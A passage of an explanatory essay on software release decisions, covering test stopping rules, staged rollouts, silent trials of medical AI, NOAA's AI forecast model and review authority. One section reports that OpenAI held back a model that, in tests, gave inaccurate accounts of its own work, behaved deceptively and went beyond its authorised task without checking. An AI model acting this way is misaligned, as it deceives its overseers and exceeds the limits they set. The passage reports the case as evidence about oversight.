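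A team that knew both rates could apply the same cost reasoning to the rare faults alone. It would stop testing when four rare faults were left, after about five years. If stress tests revealed these faults ten times as fast, it would stop after less than two years, with an expected 0.4 left. This is a strong argument for stress testing, even though stress tests can't count towards a clean record.

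A rare fault can also be one of the most harmful. A fault that appears only in a record flood appears when the most people are in danger, but the simple rule treats every missed fault as equally harmful. The number of copies in use matters too. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years may not worry a single flood office, but if 500 hospitals run the same software, it will appear at one of them about every ten years.

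The number of faults found so far is a poor guide to how many remain. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a study of two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later showed almost none in use. This may be because testers had examined those modules thoroughly and removed most of their faults, though the study had no record of testing effort. If the flood team has found few faults in its side-valley forecasts, it should check how many side-valley storms it has run before treating that as reassuring.

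Testing also brings smaller gains as it continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures in a command-and-control system and estimated its mean time to the next failure as testers removed faults. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, that estimate grew 3.7-fold, while total testing time grew 11.7-fold. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* examines 14 sets of test data. In nine of them the failure rate fell at first and then settled at a substantial level, and in four it didn't improve. Improvement typically ended after about six failures, a quarter to halfway through testing.

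### The chance of a new kind of failure

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of what testing has yet to reveal. Suppose the flood team stops making changes and runs 200 random storms of the sort it expects in use. The system fails in 19 of them. Nine failures come from a stuck gauge, six from melting snow, and the other four are each of a different kind. The chance that the next storm reveals a kind of failure not yet on the list is about

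number of kinds seen exactly once / number of tests = 4/200 = 2%

This is because any of the 200 storms was equally likely to come last, if the tests are independent. The last storm would have revealed a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared nowhere else in the list, which is true of four of the 200. If the river floods four times a year, the team should expect a new kind of failure about once in 12 years.

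The 2% estimate is based on only four such kinds, so the true chance could easily be 1% or 4%. If every kind had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but that wouldn't mean the true chance was zero. The 3/*n* bound is safer in that case and gives 1.5%.

The estimate depends on how the team classifies failures. If it counts each late warning as a separate kind, every failure is new, so it should define the kinds before the run. It also must not fix anything during the run, because a kind of failure that the team fixes on sight will appear only once, which makes the estimate meaningless. The 2% is the estimated chance of a new kind of failure and doesn't measure how much harm that failure would do.

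### A combined stopping rule

The formulas complement each other. The Dalal-Mallows rule weighs costs but can be wrong about rare faults, the Good-Turing estimate gives some warning of unseen failures, and the 3/*n* bound sets a minimum standard regardless of cost. *Game and Decision Models for Software Testing* (Ruggeri and Soyer, 2017) describes similar models that minimise cost subject to a required reliability. A team could write the following plan before testing begins.

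1. **Set the minimum standard.** For each hazard that blocks release, choose the highest acceptable failure rate *q* and plan at least 3/*q* tests. If the team wants two attempts, it needs about 3.7/*q* tests in each to keep the overall risk of passing a bad system near 5%. If it can't get enough suitable cases, it should restrict the system's use or add a separate safeguard.
2. **Find and fix faults.** Use stress tests and automated searches until the Dalal-Mallows rule says to stop. Estimate the discovery rate separately for rare, serious faults if there are enough of them.
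3. **Freeze the system and look for new kinds of failure.** Run it on cases that resemble real use. If the Good-Turing estimate is above a limit set in advance, or a new failure is serious enough to block release, go back to step 2.
4. **Run the planned tests on new cases.** Any failure ends the attempt. After a fix, the second attempt starts from zero with different cases.
5. **Keep to a final date.** If the system hasn't passed by then, the baseline stays in use, or the new system goes into use only where it has met the standard.

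Suppose the flood authority will accept an unnoticed fault in at most 1% of gauge failures and allows two attempts. Each attempt needs about 370 simulated gauge failures. Fault-finding ends near day 78, and the 200 storms give a Good-Turing estimate of 2%, below the authority's limit of 3%. If the screen misses a fault in the 212th simulated gauge failure, the team repairs the cause and runs 370 new simulations. If it misses another, the duty officer keeps using the old procedure until the developers have a better design. A system that passes must still meet the other release criteria, including the comparison with the officer on past floods.

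The plan assumes that the final tests are independent, that the version stays the same throughout and that the team notices every failure. It also assumes that the simulated cases resemble real ones, which is usually the hardest assumption to defend. If every simulated gauge fails by going silent, 370 clean tests show nothing about gauges that freeze and keep sending their last reading, and running more of the same tests wouldn't help. Before the final run, someone should compare the simulated failures with real gauges' maintenance records. Real use will still produce conditions missing from those records, so the team needs to keep testing after release.

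## Releasing in stages and deciding who may say no

A system that has passed every planned test has still never run on live data or with the people who will use it. A team can release it in stages, so that faults the tests missed turn up while few people depend on it.

The first stage is a *silent trial*, in which the system runs on live data but decision-makers do not see its outputs. Next, a few trained users work with it. It then goes into wider use within limits, with the old system still running, and finally into full use. Before each stage, the team writes down what the system must have achieved to enter it, what to measure, what would lead to withdrawal and when the stage ends. The plan for the flood-warning system might look like this.

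| Stage | Entry condition | Measurements | Withdraw if | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The system has passed its tests on past and simulated floods | Late or missing inputs; needless warnings; differences between each live forecast and a replay of the same hour | Live and replayed forecasts differ enough to change a warning | After six months that include the flood season |
| Three trained officers | Live and replayed forecasts agree | Planted misses that the officers catch; time they take to decide | They catch fewer planted misses than they do without the system | After three months |
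| Main river only, old rule still running | Officers do at least as well with the system as without it | Late and needless warnings under both systems | The new system warns too late in a flood where the old rule would have been in time | After a year |
| Full use, wherever the system has met its criteria | No unexplained late warning; all officers trained | The same, plus changes to the gauges, the river and the software | The same, or a logged hazard passes its limit | After two years, unless the authority renews permission |

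A silent trial with no end date can run for years, because the system harms nobody and no decision is due. On the date in the plan, the authority must move the system forward, send it back or drop it. It should extend a stage only if it can name a question that it would answer with the extra time.

Under a strict trigger, the authority will sometimes withdraw a good system. Suppose the new system warns too late in 10% of floods and the old rule in 17.5%, but in half of the new system's misses the old rule would have warned in time. With four floods a year, the chance of at least one such miss is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, so the authority would withdraw the better system about one year in five. Withdrawal should therefore mean going back a stage while someone looks for the cause, with a date set for deciding whether to resume.

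In the third stage, people must actually use the old system, as forecasters could when the National Weather Service kept HRRR for storms alongside RRFS. Duty officers who haven't applied the old rule for a year may not be able to when they need it. One shift a week under the old rule would keep them in practice.

### How long a silent trial should last

A silent trial tests things that a backtest does not, such as whether the inputs arrive on time and in the expected format. It is also the last chance to measure accuracy before the system influences the outcomes.

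The right length depends on how common the event is. If a system catches a share *s* of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error on that share is about

2 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

For a system that catches 60 of 100 cases, this is ten percentage points. At Michigan's hospital, where 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, collecting 100 cases would take about 1,430 hospitalisations, or roughly two weeks. The flood authority would need 25 years to collect as many. It can use its silent trial to check whether the gauge data arrive properly and how many needless warnings the system would issue, but it has to use past and simulated floods to test how often the system misses one.

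### A kidney model that failed on live patients

A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto stopped a model from reaching the clinic in its original form. The model uses an ultrasound image to estimate whether an infant with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine, will need surgery. Many cases clear up without treatment, but doctors follow the children with repeated ultrasound scans, and some children have tests involving a catheter and a radioactive tracer.

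*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of the model that ran from August to December 2020. A research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients but did not show them to the doctors, who worked as usual. The model had scored well on images held back from the original data, but it flagged every kidney in the new patients as needing surgery.

| Tested on | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
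|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back original images | Original model | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | Original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Age and side added, image format corrected | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial | The same, retrained with the first trial's data | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

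The team suspected that the new patients were younger, that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and that the images looked different even after the usual processing. The first two differences were real, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. The image difference did matter, as the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and read them in again, the AUROC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side.

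Tests on the original images could not have found this fault, because those images were all in the same format. If the hospital had gone straight to live use, the model would have wrongly marked 387 of the 523 kidneys for surgery, though doctors would probably have noticed something wrong within days.

The 0.85 may be too high, because the researchers tried several changes on the same patients and kept the one that worked, so they ran a second silent trial on new patients. It confirmed the repair, but the model still flagged 46% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. At the published rates, it would have caught about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys and raised about 290 false alarms, so four in five flags would have been wrong. Doctors could use such a model to spare some children further tests, but not to decide which children need surgery.

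Kwong and colleagues also checked whether the model worked for different groups of patients. They report a specificity above 50% in every group, though their table gives 48% for swelling on the left side. The sensitivity was 100% for girls, but only six of their kidneys were obstructed, so the result is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 39%. Many of the 711 kidney scans came from the same 202 children, so the trial contained less independent evidence than the number of scans suggests.

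### What most silent trials leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers work published from 2015 to 2025. The reviewers found 891 articles, of which 75 described a silent trial that met their criteria. Almost all reported technical scores such as AUROC and positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the outputs against diagnoses made by clinicians on site, and those that did varied greatly in thoroughness. Few discussed how staff would use the system or what patients thought of it.

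The review can only describe what researchers chose to publish. A hospital that drops a product after a bad silent trial has little reason to write a paper about it, so published trials probably make such systems look better than they are.

Some of the missing measurements are easy to make. In Toronto, Kwong and colleagues timed the software and found that an untrained user could get a prediction in under a minute. They also surveyed 44 patients and families, and 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others feared it would replace their contact with the doctor, so the team learned what it would have to explain before a live trial.

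A silent trial can't show whether people will act sensibly on the output, because nobody sees it. That question belongs to the second stage.

### Releasing a system with a declared weakness

The US National Hurricane Center took Google DeepMind's weather model through similar stages in about a year. Norcross (2026) recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that Google let forecasters run the model on past storms before the 2025 season. The Center tested AI tools with its partners before using them operationally, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). It began using the tools alongside its other models in late June 2025, and by October it trusted Google's model enough to forecast explicitly that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5. In 2026 it added the model to some of the formulas that combine several models' forecasts.

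Specialists still make the final hurricane forecast. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next.

NOAA put its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS), into use in December 2025 with a known fault. Its developers had retrained GraphCast, an earlier Google model, on NOAA's data. AIGFS forecast hurricane paths better than the physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS) at longer lead times and needed only 0.3% of the computing for a 16-day forecast, but it was worse at forecasting hurricane strength. NOAA (2025) had told users in October that intensity forecasts were "somewhat degraded", and NOAA (2025) repeated the warning in its launch announcement.

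The release was reasonable because forecasters kept the GFS. A Weather Service spokesperson said the AI models would supplement the older ones, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. A forecaster could use AIGFS to predict a storm's path and the GFS to predict its strength. Holding AIGFS back until it predicted both well would have denied forecasters its better path forecasts.

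But declaring a weakness protects users less than restricting the system does, because every user has to know about the weakness and remember it. NOAA listed the problem under "area for future improvement", which a busy reader could easily think is minor. NOAA could protect users better by putting a warning on every intensity forecast or by leaving intensity out.

The remedy came seven months later, on 27 July, when the National Weather Service put a new version into use (*Implementation of the Artificial Intelligance Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)*, 2026). The first version had learned by minimising squared error at each grid point. This measure penalises a model twice for putting a hurricane slightly off its true position, once where it missed the storm and once where it wrongly forecast one, so the model learns to forecast weak, blurred storms. The developers replaced it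 with a measure that favours blurred forecasts less. They report better forecasts of hurricane intensity and rainfall, but their notice gives no figures.

NOAA's records conflict on when the repair happened. An entry dated December 2025 in the *Change Log* (2025) describes version 1.0 as having a similar new measure and hurricane intensity "comparable to the GFS forecast". But the launch announcement that month described intensity as worse, and the July notice lists the new measure as part of version 1.1. The log entry may describe version 1.1 under the wrong number. Anyone who relied on the log in the 2026 hurricane season could have trusted intensity forecasts that NOAA had warned against. A team that releases a system with a declared weakness should keep one dated list of weaknesses for each version and refer to it in every other document.

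Public monitoring of the AI models also came late. On 17 June, six months after launch, the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced websites showing the models' scores. Shi, Bentley and colleagues (2026) used the same verification system in *Development of Operational Verification Capability* to confirm that version 1.0 forecast large-scale pressure patterns better than the GFS. They list measures designed for AI models as future work.

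### Testing after release

*Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*, in the journal *Information Systems Research*, concludes that developers of large programs built for a single customer should release earlier if they plan to keep testing after release. More undiscovered bugs remain on release day, but users suffer fewer failures in total and the expected cost is lower. Much of the theory about when to release software assumes instead that testing stops on release day.

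A simplified example shows how releasing a system with more faults can lead to fewer failures. Suppose, as in the earlier stopping example, that a system starts with 100 faults and testing finds each at a rate of 0.05 a day. In use, each remaining fault causes a failure about once every 100 days. Developers repair only the faults that testers find, and users keep the system until day 1,000.

| Plan | Faults left at release | Failures in first 30 days of use | Failures by day 1,000 |
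|---|---|---|---|
| Test until day 78, then release and stop | 2.0 | 0.6 | 19 |
| Release on day 50, keep testing until day 120 | 8.2 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Test until day 120, then release | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

Early release doubles the failures in the first month, but continued testing then removes faults that would have affected users for years. If every fault were repaired as soon as it caused a failure in use, the totals would be much closer, at about 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, but in the same order.

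The third plan has the fewest failures, which shows that the benefit comes from the extra testing. In this example, releasing on day 50 instead of day 120 gives 70 more days of use but 1.6 more failures. For payroll software that is probably worthwhile, since the customer can correct a wrong payslip.

If a failure can kill, the answer depends on how many people would die under the old system in those 70 days. Waiting leads to more deaths if the old flood rule would result in three deaths in that time and the new system's extra failures in one, but early release is the deadlier choice if the old rule is nearly as good. A rule against any release with known or likely faults doesn't account for deaths under the old system, and converting everything to money can hide the deaths that the new system causes.

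Several conditions have to hold before a team can rely on testing after release:

- **Someone notices each failure.** A flood without a warning is obvious, but a sepsis case that an alert missed may look like an ordinary death.
- **The team can repair the system quickly.** A weekly retraining may be fast enough for a flood forecast, but a manufacturer may need a regulator's approval.
- **Repairs don't create new faults.** The example assumes they never do, but retraining often does.
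- **Those at risk have some say.** A company that orders custom software accepts the early failures in return for an earlier start. A patient or a riverside resident has usually agreed to nothing.
- **The number of copies is small at first.** The same fault in 500 hospitals does 500 times the damage before anyone repairs it.

The team can divide its testing by hazard class. Hazards that block release need their full tests beforehand. Testing for hazards that limit use, or that the team merely records, can continue after release, because the old system or a second person will catch many of the failures.

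### A release that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished language model meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision, after its own tests. The model had been due for release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than its predecessor and in some cases gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first.

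This was a familiar kind of regression. OpenAI had described the released model, GPT-6 Astra, as better than an earlier one at staying within its authorised scope. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, GPT-6.1 Astra had corrected a tendency to laziness. Training it to do more of the work may also have made it more likely to do things nobody had asked for, though OpenAI hasn't said that this was the cause.

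OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the hold delayed OpenAI by at most about seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated the new model's cybersecurity risk "critical", and the model is the company's first public one rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

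Neither Bloomberg nor InfoCity reports how GPT-6.2 did on the tests of honesty and scope that its predecessor had failed. The September decision is good evidence that an internal team can stop a valuable product, but weaker evidence that the fault is gone, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the reports don't give a figure for the bar, so nobody outside can check whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November.

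### What makes a refusal count

The person who can refuse a release needs enough knowledge to find the problems, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get things changed. American bank regulators use the term *effective challenge* for critical review by people with these qualities. A junior analyst who reports to the model's developer may have the knowledge but lacks the independence and standing.

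The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which three agencies issued together in April 2026, replaced the general guidance of 2011 (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering (SR 21-8). The agencies ask banks to match their effort to a model's *materiality*, which consists of *exposure* (how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output) and *purpose* (what the bank uses the output for). If a model matters little, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes that would make it matter more. A model that determines the capital for a large portfolio needs rigorous, independent testing.

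Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank has an urgent need, the agencies accept earlier use with limits or closer monitoring, much like the third stage of the flood plan.

The agencies consider the guidance most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative AI and AI agents from it because these are new and changing fast. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that scores loan applications, though it does cover a conventional neural network that does the same job. Banks should still manage the excluded tools under their own policies. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, announces a coming request for information on banks' use of AI.

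SR 26-2 also has no binding force. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank just for not following it, although they may act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A validator whom the board overrules can't point to a rule that the bank has broken. Under the traffic-light backtest, by contrast, ten exceptions in a year raise a bank's capital requirement no matter who objects.

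#### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA can refuse a medical device outright, but a manufacturer that had to apply again every time it significantly retrained its software might leave a worse version in use. Since December 2022, American law has let manufacturers seek advance approval for changes through a *predetermined change control plan*.

Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan for an AI device describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, including the criteria it must meet, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need the ordinary review.

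This way, people debate the criteria before they see the results, as they should. The protection depends on the comparison the plan requires. If each update only has to match the previous version, performance can decline gradually over many updates. A plan also can't cover a change that nobody foresaw. The Toronto hospital could have planned to retrain its model each year on new patients, but it is unlikely to have listed a new file format as a risk.

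#### Who decides at each stage

For the flood system, the authority could divide the decisions as follows. The developers may withdraw a version at any time. Someone outside the team checks the entry conditions and may refuse the next stage, but must name the failed criterion and the evidence that would change the decision. Any duty officer may switch back to the old rule immediately, without asking permission. Only the head of the authority may switch the new system on again or accept a failed criterion, and must give the reasons in writing.

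The head should also receive a regular estimate of the harm caused by the old system's errors. A reviewer who is blamed for every bad release but never for a harmful delay has good reason to keep asking for more tests.

Outsiders may also seek a say in releases. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without external safety checks, Asianet Newsable reports. Such checks would be independent, unlike OpenAI's own tests, but courts are slow to decide whether a particular version is ready.

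### Should silent trials be compulsory?

Melissa McCradden, a co-author of both the Toronto study and the review, wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine, because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). No formal guidelines exist yet, but the project she leads is writing some. The Toronto model is strong evidence for her view, because a fault that made it useless appeared only on live data.

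Supporters can also point out that many products receive little testing. HealthDay (2026) reports a study by Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA. Only three had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness, and just 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials. These figures show a lack of evidence, not harm, and some of the devices may work very well. A silent trial wouldn't establish their effectiveness anyway, because it can't change what happens to patients.

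The opposing argument is that every extra requirement keeps better systems out of use. The hurricane forecasts show what can be lost. Jacobs (2025) reports in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* that, in preliminary figures for 13 storms in 2025, Google's model misplaced the storm by an average of 165 nautical miles five days ahead, compared with 360 for the GFS. Brian McNoldy, who calculated the figures, says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that forecasters are uneasy because they don't know why the model is right. If the Hurricane Center had waited for an explanation, it would have gone without better forecasts for at least two seasons.

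However, the 195-mile gap overstates the harm of waiting, because the Center never relied on the GFS alone. Its official forecasts are the fairer baseline, though Google's model beat those too. The Center also tested AI tools before using them and gave them more influence as they performed well, so the case is better evidence for quick testing in stages than for less testing.

Compulsory silent trials would burden small hospitals most. Kwong and colleagues say that a silent trial needs enough patients, people who understand AI, data storage and a senior clinician who can secure funding. A hospital that lacks these might have to go without a useful tool or wait for a larger neighbour to share its staff. The evidence on delay in medicine is also mixed, with conflicting results on sepsis alerts and time to antibiotics.

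Requiring a trial seems justified where an error could do serious harm and staff would probably not notice it, provided the trial has an end date and small hospitals get help. The rule should specify what to check, including the data feed, false alarms and results for each group of patients, but let the trial's length depend on how common the event is. If every system had to record 100 events, a large hospital could finish a sepsis trial in weeks, but the flood towns would wait a generation for their warnings.
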